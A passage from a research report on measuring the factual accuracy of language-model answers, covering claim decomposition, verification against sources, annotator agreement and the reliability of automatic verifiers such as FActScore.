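Neither Krishna's team nor Bologna's compared the two methods on items whose correct ratings were already known, so we can't tell from their agreement figures which method catches more errors. In a separate test, Krishna's team changed a name or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly. Clause-level checking can therefore be accurate when the rater has the source, but nobody rated whole summaries containing the same errors. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes models make.

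Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tested the link between agreement and accuracy by checking one set of labels against others. They used 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit, mostly under a page long. Three freelancers judged each summary sentence by sentence, and their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.85. Three of the researchers then judged each summary as a whole, without seeing the freelancers' labels, and discussed each disagreement until they reached a verdict. A third group judged whole summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

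After reviewing and pooling the results, the researchers counted 60 flawed summaries. The sentence raters had found 35 of them (58%) and the authors had found 43 (72%), even though the authors' agreement before discussion was only 0.27. The authors found 19 flawed summaries that the sentence raters had passed, but missed 11 that the sentence raters had caught. The group with GPT-4's suggestions found 50 of the 60, but also faulted 15 of the 36 sound summaries.

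The missed errors were often small changes in meaning. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but in the summary the same man does both.

The authors knew the subject well, cared about the result and discussed their verdicts. Any of these could explain their lead, so it doesn't show that whole-summary rating is more accurate. A pilot in the same study suggests that the choice of raters can matter more than the method. When rating whole summaries, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed 97%, while freelancers from Upwork, a site for hiring professionals, passed 64%. The Upwork freelancers who later rated sentence by sentence also passed about 64%, although the rules for combining votes were different.

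### Raters who mark errors themselves often mark different ones

Raters can also read a text and highlight whatever they think is wrong, instead of judging parts chosen in advance. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tried this with hotel highlights, the short selling points that a model writes from a hotel's description. Two crowdworkers marked errors in each of 496 examples. The overlap between the two workers' marks was only 0.28 to 0.34, where 1 means identical marks. It fell to 0.11 to 0.20 when marks counted as matching only if the workers also named the same type of error.

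A low overlap score can exaggerate how much annotators disagree. In the Curie answer from the start of this report, one person might highlight "1935" and another "She died in 1935", though both have found the same error. The shared text is all of the first mark but only 4 of the 16 characters in the second, so the overlap score is 0.4 under the formula used in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) describes this kind of mismatch among people marking unsupported claims in research papers, although some annotators also did not mark a passage that others had highlighted.

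Many of the marks behind the hotel result were wrong, so differences in where marks begin and end don't explain it. Experts in the field checked 60 of the marks and found no real error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked details as errors when they couldn't quickly find them in a long description. Only 24% of the workers had passed the attention checks, so the result is a poor test of what careful people can do.

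Even in translation, where marking errors is established practice, the overlap between human annotators was at most 0.51 in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

These results are consistent with the higher agreement on clauses and sentences because the tasks differ. A person who marks errors freely has to find each one, decide where it starts and ends, and remember to check everything else. Unmarked text may be correct or unchecked. A rater with a fixed list of statements has to give a verdict on each one, so it is clear what they judged. The hotel study therefore supports choosing the parts before rating begins.

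### Which qualities to rate whole and which in parts

For factual correctness, the evidence favours rating a fixed list of parts. The verdicts vary less, and short answers are compared more fairly with long ones. Rating the parts took Bologna's physicians about twice as long, but rating only some of them may be enough. The list should also include some items with known answers, to measure how many errors the raters miss.

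Raters should still see the whole answer while they judge each part. The clearest example comes from research on translation. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a machine translation of a news article that gave one festival two different names. Each sentence looked acceptable alone, so only someone who read both could see the mistake. Bologna and colleagues warn that sentence ratings of medical answers may also miss errors that arise between sentences, for instance in dosages.

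Showing raters the full text may also improve agreement. In Castilho (2020), *On the Same Page?*, professional translators rated either isolated sentences or whole documents. They agreed more on isolated sentences when judging how much of the meaning the translation kept, but the results for fluency were mixed. In a second experiment, described in Castilho (2021), *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, translators scored each sentence with the full text available. Agreement came much closer to the level for isolated sentences, and the translators felt more confident in their scores. Both experiments were small, with five and eight translators.

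The first experiment also shows why a yes/no error flag is a poor choice for long texts. One pair of translators agreed perfectly about whether each document contained an error, because every document did.

Relevance is better rated on the whole answer, since a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. The same probably applies to whether an answer contradicts itself or misleads through statements that are each true. The rating form should cover these qualities separately from correctness, so that raters can record that an answer is accurate but unhelpful.

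Neither method works well for missing information, such as an omitted drug warning. Bologna and colleagues suggest giving raters a checklist of risks. The news-summary experiment in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* supports the general idea. The researchers listed the facts in a reference summary, and raters checked which of them appeared in each system's summary. Agreement was 0.76, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for whole-summary scores. Rating in parts can therefore catch omissions if raters work from a list of what the answer should contain. For a patient's question, someone with medical knowledge would have to write that list.

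## Splitting an answer into claims

Rating a fixed list of parts works only if the list is good. When the splitter (the person or model that writes the claims) leaves out a false statement, the verifier never looks it up. Here is the Curie answer as a list of atomic claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie studied at the Sorbonne.
4. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
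5. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie.
6. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel.
7. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
8. Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium.
9. Marie Curie died in 1935.

Warsaw and 1867 are in separate claims because a source could confirm one and contradict the other. The two men who shared the Physics prize are in separate claims for the same reason. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs model splitters to split any conjunction whose parts could get different verdicts. A strict splitter would therefore divide claim 8 into radium and polonium, giving ten claims. The list above keeps them together because they are the one reason given for one prize.

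A splitter could also use larger units, which would change the score.

| Unit | Parts in the Curie answer | Parts with an error | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Clause | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| Atomic claim | 9 | 1 | 89% |

Sentences are the easiest unit to produce, and they keep most of their context. But if a sentence named the wrong co-winner of the Physics prize, its correct statement about the Chemistry prize would fail too. With clauses, only the part about the Physics prize would fail, and with atomic claims, only the claim naming the co-winner. Atomic claims need more rewriting, though, which can introduce mistakes.

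The nine claims also overlap. Claims 5 and 6 repeat claim 4, so if the answer had dated the Physics prize to 1904, that one error would make all three claims fail and lower precision from 8/9 to 5/9. The splitter could leave the year out of claims 5 and 6, but some claims need it. John Bardeen shared two Physics prizes with different people, so a claim about his co-winners has to include the year.

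*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) avoids the problem by attaching details to a core statement. The core here would be "Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics", and the qualifiers would be "in 1903", "with Pierre Curie" and "with Henri Becquerel". The verifier reads all four pieces together but marks which ones are wrong, so a wrong year counts as one error out of four.

### What counts as atomic

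Researchers define "atomic" in several ways. *CREDENCE* (2026) defines an atomic claim as one that contains at most one independently verifiable assertion. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) call it an indivisible minimal fact, but describe the definition as contentious. They borrow from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact was a property of an individual or a relation between individuals.

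None of these definitions specifies exactly when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson therefore leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split.

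Grammar provides a more definite point at which to stop splitting. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) presents QASemConsistency, a method that splits text into predicates (the words for events or states) and their arguments (such as who was involved and when). It writes each link between a predicate and an argument as a question and answer. "Marie Curie died in 1935" becomes "Who died? Marie Curie", which is correct, and "When did someone die? In 1935", which is wrong.

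This produced an average of 6.3 question-answer pairs per sentence, compared with 4.1 claims from FActScore's method. For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others, so a larger unit would have mixed correct and incorrect information. Crowdworkers agreed well on the verdicts, scoring 0.67 to 0.78 across three kinds of text, where 0 is chance agreement.

But smaller units also raise the score. One news summary in the study reported that a man had died of measles, when the article said the cause of death was still unknown. With FActScore's method, one of five claims passed. With question-answer pairs, 7 of 12 passed, partly because pairs such as "Who died? A man" are easy to get right. The split also didn't fully isolate the false claim, since one pair marked as supported had the answer "A man who died of measles".

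Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, define the right size for a claim as the size the verifier handles best, so it can change with the verifier. Across their test texts, FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims, their trained splitter produced 8.1, and a method that learns when to split produced 1.7.

"Atomic" therefore has no stable definition, and precision scores are comparable only if they come from the same splitter. The rule about different verdicts is a workable guide to where to split, as long as the splitter also stops before producing claims nobody would dispute. Whether smaller claims lead to better verdicts is a separate question.

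### Which statements to check

The Curie answer makes only factual claims, but many answers also include opinions, advice and encouragement. If the answer called Curie's life inspiring, a verifier might find no source for that opinion and count it as unsupported, which would lower the score even though the opinion is not a factual error. The splitter should therefore leave such statements out.

How many statements remain depends on the kind of answer. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a checkable claim in 63% of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In Chinese answers to general questions, Zhang and colleagues classed 85% of sentences as factual. People don't always agree on what is checkable. Agreement among the Copilot annotators rose from 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

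Some sentences need trimming. A splitter should keep the numbers of stars and stripes in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" but drop "iconic". Other sentences have two possible meanings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one.

Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson built, sets a sentence aside if the question and surrounding text don't make its meaning clear. With the models they tested, it set aside at most 5.4% of sentences. Setting a sentence aside is better than guessing what it means, but any false statement in it goes unchecked, so anyone using this rule should report how many sentences it removed.

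### Making claims self-contained

The splitter may have to add words, as well as replace pronouns, to make a claim self-contained. Claim 7 adds the word "Nobel", because "the 1911 Chemistry prize" is clear only after the earlier mention of the Nobel Prize in Physics. The splitter should take any additions from the question and the answer, not from outside knowledge. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see what it added.

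A claim that names its subject may still lack the context needed to check it. Suppose an answer includes the claim that Miller "has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If a splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search could return pages about a Miller who designs buildings. The verifier would then mark the claim as supported, using evidence about the wrong person.

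Dates, quantities, negations and conditions can also change a verdict. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without the last phrase, the figure may appear to contradict a source that counts the whole country. If every detail were in one claim, a wrong year would make the correct population figure fail too. This is the main argument for splitting a sentence into a core statement and separate qualifiers, as they do.

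Researchers tested TriQua on GPT-4 answers about subjects such as business and virology, using two language models as judges. About 98% of TriQua's claims preserved the meaning of the answer, compared with 96% to 97% for VeriScore, which writes qualifiers into full sentences, and 91% to 93% for RefChecker, which uses short subject-relation-object statements without qualifiers. More of VeriScore's claims were self-contained (97% to 98%, against 94% to 95% for TriQua), but the researchers found that it sometimes added context that was not in the answer.

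Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test of whether a claim has enough context. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker searches for evidence for both versions. If the verdicts differ, the missing context mattered. For instance, the checker might reject "John Smith supports government regulations" because Smith opposes regulating AI, even though the answer was about a podcast on electric vehicles.

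### How a bad split changes the result

Each mistake in the table starts from the Curie answer, whose only error is the year of death.

| Mistake | Bad split | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dangling pronoun | "She died in 1935." | The verifier doesn't know whose death to look up. |
| Lost qualifier | "Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics." | The claim suggests that Curie won alone, so a strict verifier may reject it. |
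| Invented content | "Marie Curie died in 1934." | The splitter has corrected the error, and the answer scores 9 out of 9. |
| Duplicate | "Marie Curie was born in 1867" and "Marie Curie's year of birth was 1867" | One correct fact counts twice, and the score rises to 9 out of 10. |
| Omission | No claim about Curie's death | The error disappears, and the answer scores 8 out of 8. |

The last three mistakes make the answer look better than it is. The silent correction is especially hard to catch because the verifier sees only a true claim. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter can turn a false statement into a true claim this way and give a model credit for accuracy it did not have.

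### How much the score depends on the splitter

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by changing the splitter while keeping the biographies and the verifier the same. Each of 12 language models had written biographies of 500 people. Most of the splitters were language models with different instructions or examples. One used a grammar parser called PredPatt, and a model turned the parser's fragments into sentences.

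The researchers also introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that are supported by the sentences they came from. It uses the same kind of verifier as FActScore, but checks each claim against its original sentence instead of an encyclopedia. The table shows four of the splitters.

| Splitter | DecompScore | Claims supported by the original sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
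| Examples based on Russell's theory | 42.3 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's own method | 31.7 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| WiCE | 20.0 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 29.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The same biographies therefore scored from 24.1% to 35.3%. Most of this range comes from PredPatt, which turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", something an encyclopedia is unlikely to state. Among the splitters that used language models, average scores varied by only about two points, though that could still matter when comparing two similar models.

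The splitter can also change which model looks best. GPT-4's biographies scored highest with every language-model splitter but came third with PredPatt, behind those of ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B.

Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's splitter, this raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%, although it removed fewer than 2% of the claims. This is probably because the dataset included refusals, such as apologies for having no information about a person. A splitter may invent claims from a refusal, and deleting them leaves nothing to score.

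A splitter gets a high DecompScore by producing many small claims that stay faithful to the text. The measure is based on the assumption that smaller claims are better, so it can't show when a splitter has split the text too finely. Huang points out that a splitter could also raise its score by restating the same claim in different words.

### Measuring completeness and repetition

Huang's DecMetrics scores a split in three ways. Completeness measures whether the claims together cover the original text, and correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. The third measure, semantic entropy, is higher when the claims are more varied. It groups claims that imply one another, then calculates

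−Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. If all nine Curie claims were unrelated, the result would be log 9, or about 2.20. Because claims 4 to 6 form one group and claims 7 and 8 another, it is about 1.68. Two more paraphrases of claim 2 would lower it further, whereas they would raise DecompScore.

High variety is of little use if the claims are wrong. In Huang's test, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had by far the highest entropy, at 2.62, but scored only 11% for correctness. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 96% for completeness and 95% for correctness. Huang's own splitter, which has fewer than a billion parameters, scored 94% for completeness and 99% for correctness.

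The test provides little evidence about long sentences, because its texts split into only 1.5 claims on average. The model that computes the measures is also specialized. It was 99% accurate on data made the same way as its training data, but only 83% and 72% accurate on two standard tests of whether one sentence implies another.

Metropolitansky and Larson measured more fully what splitters leave out, comparing Claimify with three earlier splitters on 396 long Copilot answers. A model broke each sentence into pieces of information, marked each piece as checkable or not, and looked for it among the splitters' claims.

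| Splitter | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable pieces kept | Uncheckable pieces left out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful to the answer, but they missed 44% of the checkable information. Someone who read only the claims would have no reason to suspect the omission. DnD kept the most checkable information but also included most of the opinions and other uncheckable material. Roughly a fifth of each splitter's claims failed the context test.

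Claimify's overall lead calls for some caution because the same researchers designed both the splitter and the test, and GPT-4o did both the splitting and the judging. The researchers checked samples by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o about whether a claim followed from the answer for 5 of 80 claims.

### Why medical advice is harder to split

FActScore's splitter uses examples from biographies, where most sentences state a fact about a named person, but medical advice often depends on the patient's circumstances. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer saying that if some tests are rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". FActScore's method split this into three claims: that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and that "they" may recommend a specialist.

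The answer said only that the tests might be rare or uncommon, but the extracted claims present both as fact. The claim about the specialist drops the condition and doesn't say who "they" are. No medical reference could confirm or refute any of these claims, so a sensible answer would lose marks.

MedScore gives the splitter eight medical examples and tells it to keep conditions and turn advice into statements. The researchers tried it on 300 answers that a model had adapted from doctors' replies on a Reddit forum and labelled the claims from three of the answers by hand.

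| Splitter | Claims from three answers | Valid claims | Answers with no claims, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 (19%) | 0% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 (90%) | 15% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 (72%) | 0% |

VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims because it extracted so few. MedScore extracted three times as many valid claims, though four of its 39 claims had lost a condition or other detail. Three answers are too few for a precise comparison, and the researchers had developed MedScore on this dataset. MedScore found no claims in 10% of a second set of answers, written by Yahoo users, though some of those answers may have contained nothing to check.

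Turning advice into a statement can hide a mistake. "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is neither true nor false, so a splitter might write "Ibuprofen relieves pain". A medical source would support that claim even if the patient had mentioned a stomach ulcer, which makes ibuprofen risky. The claim needs to include the ulcer, so the splitter has to read the patient's question as well as the answer.

### How to tell that a split has gone wrong

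The simplest check is to compare a sample of claims with the original answers. Checking each claim against its answer reveals invented content and lost conditions, while going through the answer to see whether the claims cover it reveals omissions. Having someone read the claims without the answer also helps catch unclear references, since a person who has just read about Marie Curie may not notice that "she" is unclear.

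Such a check need not take long. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers. They found one claim that misrepresented its answer, 13 that didn't make sense on their own, and three that had been left out. The answers were biographies and texts on science and geography, so the error rate may not be as low for medical advice.

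Models can check larger samples, but different models may flag different claims as faulty. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger used two models to check TriQua's claims for misused qualifiers. Each model flagged 1% to 2% of cases, but agreement between the two was only 0.41 to 0.42.

The number of claims can also point to problems with the splitting. On the doctors' answers, FActScore's method produced 4.2 claims per sentence, MedScore 2.0 and VeriScore 0.6. Fewer than one claim per sentence in a text full of facts suggests omissions, while a very high number suggests duplicates or trivial claims. If a method finds no claims in an answer, a person needs to read the answer before recording a score.

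A splitter can silently correct an error in the answer, and this is easy to miss because the resulting claim looks right. One way to test for it is to change a date in a correct answer, run the splitter, and see whether the wrong date appears in the list of claims. It also helps to run a second splitter on the same answers. If the ranking of the models changes, as it did for GPT-4 with PredPatt, at least one of the splits should be checked more closely.

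## Checking each claim against sources

Once the claims are ready, the verifier has to choose a source, find the relevant passage and give a verdict.

### Choosing the source

If the answer cites a page for a claim, the verifier can check whether that page supports it, but this leaves claims without a citation unchecked. A citation is also a poor sign that a claim is accurate. When Min and colleagues tested the search engine PerplexityAI, it gave citations for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that Wikipedia did not.

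Checking every answer against the same fixed reference, such as an encyclopedia or a set of medical guidelines, makes scores comparable. The open web covers far more, but its pages often contradict each other, so the verifier also has to decide which ones to trust.

Checking against a fixed reference also means that true claims count as unsupported if the reference omits them. To estimate how often this happens, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for support for 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which they found on Google Books. With a sample of only 30, the share among all such claims could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

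Gaps in Wikipedia explain only a small part of ChatGPT's trouble with obscure subjects. The share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. Even if a tenth of the unsupported claims about the least-known people were true, only about 24% of all claims about them would be correct.

### Finding the passage

The automatic version of FActScore retrieves five passages of up to 256 tokens each, all from the Wikipedia page about the person. This excludes passages about people with similar names, but it also misses facts recorded elsewhere, such as Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul*.

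Some claims can't be checked against a single passage. For example, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actor Julia Faye's notable films. To reject this claim, a checker has to establish that Faye's page doesn't mention the film and that the film's page doesn't mention Faye. A checker given only five short passages can't do this because it doesn't see the whole of either page.

Other claims need evidence from more than one document. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which tests models that check text against documents, a sentence counts as supported if any one document supports it. Under this rule, "Marie Curie outlived Henri Becquerel" would count as unsupported if the two dates of death were in separate documents. A verifier can avoid this problem by reading the documents together.

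When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the verifier, retrieval caused most of the wrong verdicts they examined. In 70% of the 30 wrong verdicts they sampled, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, irrelevant passages misled ChatGPT, which gave the correct verdict when it was given only the right passage. Changing the search program made almost no difference. Current models can read whole pages at once, which should help with cases like *Cleopatra*, but not with facts that the source leaves out.

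### Giving the verdict

A source can support a claim, contradict it or leave the question open.

| Claim | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Warsaw as the place of birth | Supported |
| Marie Curie died in 1935. | A date of death in 1934 | Contradicted |
| Marie Curie studied at the Sorbonne. | Nothing about Curie's studies | Inconclusive |

FActScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "not supported", but they need different corrections. An editor should change a year of death that the source contradicts, but only needs to find a better source for an inconclusive claim about the Sorbonne.

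The verifier also needs a rule for claims that are literally true but misleading. Min and colleagues told their annotators to reject such claims. For example, the annotators should reject the claim that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced unless the answer later mentions that they remarried.

Annotators also had to judge each claim in the context of its original sentence. In the instructions' example, the sentence states that Curie won the Chemistry prize while at the Sorbonne, so annotators should accept the claim "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" only if she was there when she won.

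A verifier can misjudge numbers even when it has the right passages. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had reached a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One passage gave that figure, and another gave 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and labelled the claim "conflicting" instead of true.

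The wording of the verifier's task also affects its verdicts. Min and colleagues got better verdicts by asking a model whether a claim was true or false than by having it turn the claim into a question and compare answers. This held for all three systems they tested. To check the claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect, for example, the model using the second method asked for Oboh's job and got the answer "Vice President". Both jobs were correct, but the claim failed because they didn't match.

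### How consistently people give verdicts

For the human version of FActScore, Min and colleagues hired freelancers who listed fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour qualification test. The annotators searched Wikipedia, including pages other than the biography subject's own, and ignored what they already knew. For each supported claim, they selected a sentence that backed it, or could select a section or a whole article if no single sentence was enough. Two annotators independently checked the same biography for 10% of the biographies.

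| System | Claims supported | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 96% | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90% | 0.82 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 88% | 0.73 |

The last column roughly corrects agreement for chance, using how often annotators chose each label (supported, not supported or irrelevant). A score of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction is largest for PerplexityAI because most of its claims were supported.

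Agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, the most accurate of the three systems. Min and colleagues suspect that its errors were subtler because it already used a search engine. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but agreement may also be lower for newer models if the obvious errors disappear first.

The researchers attributed about 70% of disagreements to claims that allowed more than one reasonable verdict, and 21% to annotators' mistakes. For example, one claim described the actor Chadwick Boseman as a producer. He had produced a single music video, so either verdict is defensible. Such disputes arose even in biographies, which contain few debatable claims.

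The recheck of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims, which included the one about Arbore, shows what else the label can cover.

| What the recheck found | Claims out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 |
| Wikipedia doesn't mention it, though it probably would if the claim were true | 7 |
| The claim is an opinion, often copied from Wikipedia | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
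| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

Fewer than half of the claims contradicted a particular sentence. One of these was the claim that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. The five opinions are better seen as splitting errors, since a splitter should have left them out.

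This recheck covered only claims that annotators had rejected, so it can't show how many false claims they had accepted. Measuring that would require test claims with known answers or a second check of the claims they had marked as supported.

### Why an accurate average can hide wrong verdicts

FActScore's automatic estimator labels a claim true or false, depending on which answer the language model assigns the higher probability. One version adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses text from Wikipedia to estimate the probability of the hidden word. The claim fails this test if the average probability is too low. This version counts a claim as supported only if it passes both tests.

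The second test can catch claims that only sound plausible. Given the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, the model answered "True", apparently because of his name. The word test rejected the claim using a passage that described Oboh as a Canadian architect.

Min and colleagues report that their estimator comes within two percentage points of the human score, but this is true only if one picks the best version of the estimator for each system. The table shows three versions, two of which used LLaMA 7B, a small open model.

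| Verifier | InstructGPT (human score 42.5%) | ChatGPT (human score 58.3%) | PerplexityAI (human score 71.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, both tests | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| LLaMA, true-or-false test only | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| ChatGPT, true-or-false test only | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

No version came within two points for all three systems. A developer with a new model would need some human labels to know which version to use.

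A verifier's average score can be almost exactly right even when individual verdicts are wrong, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If the verifier passes ten false claims and rejects ten true ones, the score doesn't change.

The LLaMA version with both tests was off by only 0.4 points for ChatGPT's biographies. To judge its individual verdicts, the researchers used F1, a measure that falls both when a verifier misses unsupported claims and when it rejects supported ones:

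F1 = 2 × correct rejections / (unsupported claims + rejected claims).

At the rate human annotators found for ChatGPT, about 417 of 1,000 claims would be unsupported, and this verifier would reject 413. Its F1 was 70.5%, so the number of correct rejections would be 0.705 × (417 + 413) / 2, or about 293. The verifier would therefore miss 124 unsupported claims and wrongly reject 120 supported ones. Its average score would nearly match the human one, even though about 24% of its verdicts would be wrong.

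ChatGPT's verdicts were more accurate, even though its average score was further off. By the same calculation, its F1 of 80.2% implies about 152 wrong verdicts in 1,000. About 110 of these would be missed errors and only 42 false alarms, so they would not cancel out, and the estimated score was nearly seven points too high. These counts are approximate because the F1 scores and the averages come from slightly different lists of claims.

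Both verifiers can still be useful for ranking systems. The LLaMA version with both tests and the ChatGPT version each ranked the three systems correctly. Their scores also correlated at 0.99 across biographies written by 12 models and by people.

A verifier's mistakes may cancel out for one kind of text but not for another. The LLaMA version that scored ChatGPT almost exactly right scored PerplexityAI about ten points too low. In a small trial with ChatGPT's summaries of research papers on language technology, the automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%. A test of a verifier should therefore report missed errors and false alarms separately, as well as the difference in average scores.

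### Do smaller claims get better verdicts?

A small claim might seem easier to judge because it gives the verifier less to keep track of. *MiniCheck* reports a direct test of this on ten datasets, in which human annotators had labelled most of the sentences as supported or unsupported by a document. Models judged each sentence whole, then judged it again after a splitter had divided it into claims, usually two to four. A split sentence counted as supported only if all its claims were judged supported.

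Splitting sentences into claims raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6%, but cost two to four times as much. These percentages give equal weight to accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences. Among smaller models built for fact-checking, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

One likely reason is that false alarms add up. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of correct sentences that contain three claims. Splitting a sentence into claims may help the verifier notice a false detail, but it also creates more chances to reject a true one.

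The models in this test already had the right document. *MiniCheck* notes in a footnote that splitting may still be necessary when the verifier has to search for evidence. A single search for the whole Curie answer is unlikely to return good evidence for all nine claims.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting claims helps when each part comes with its own evidence. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Three doctoral students labelled each part and highlighted the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The scores are F1, averaged over true and false rumours.

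| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.549 |

The only clear gain came when the model had both matching evidence and the correct verdict on every part. With matching evidence alone, it did slightly worse than without splitting. Correct verdicts on the parts also reveal much of the answer, so the 0.627 result reflects ideal conditions and shouldn't be expected in practice.

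A practical system has to produce those verdicts itself. When Qwen produced them, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence but only 0.434 with repeated evidence. The 0.596 is higher than the score for whole rumours, but it varied too much between runs to be strong evidence of a gain.

Akhter and colleagues argue that a verifier does less harm by leaving a part undecided than by giving a wrong verdict. Their results don't clearly support this. A more cautious verifier left 35% of the parts undecided, compared with 16% for Qwen, but its verdicts led to a similar score of 0.584 with matching evidence. It identified only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for Qwen.

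The researchers also tried splitting without verdicts or matching evidence on two other collections of claims. The score fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on the one covering many subjects, and the change was too small to be meaningful on the one about COVID-19. All these tests used a single model and short claims, so they are only indirect evidence about long chatbot answers.

Splitting didn't help with numerical claims either. Chungkham and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reason through each claim ten times, with and without sub-questions about its parts. When they took the most common verdict, the F1 score was 46.4% with sub-questions and 46.2% without. When a second model chose the best line of reasoning instead, the score was 51.8% with sub-questions and 53.2% without. Some sub-questions were about side issues, which distracted the model from the main point.

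### Fitting the claim to the verifier

The best size for a claim may depend on the model that checks it. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, joined facts from biographies into claims of different sizes and had several small models check them. With retrieved passages, one model was most confident when each claim contained a single fact, and another when each contained four.

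The researchers then trained a program to decide when to keep splitting a claim. The program received a reward when splitting made the verifier more confident, meaning that the verifier gave a higher probability to one of the two verdicts. For claims from PerplexityAI that joined two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

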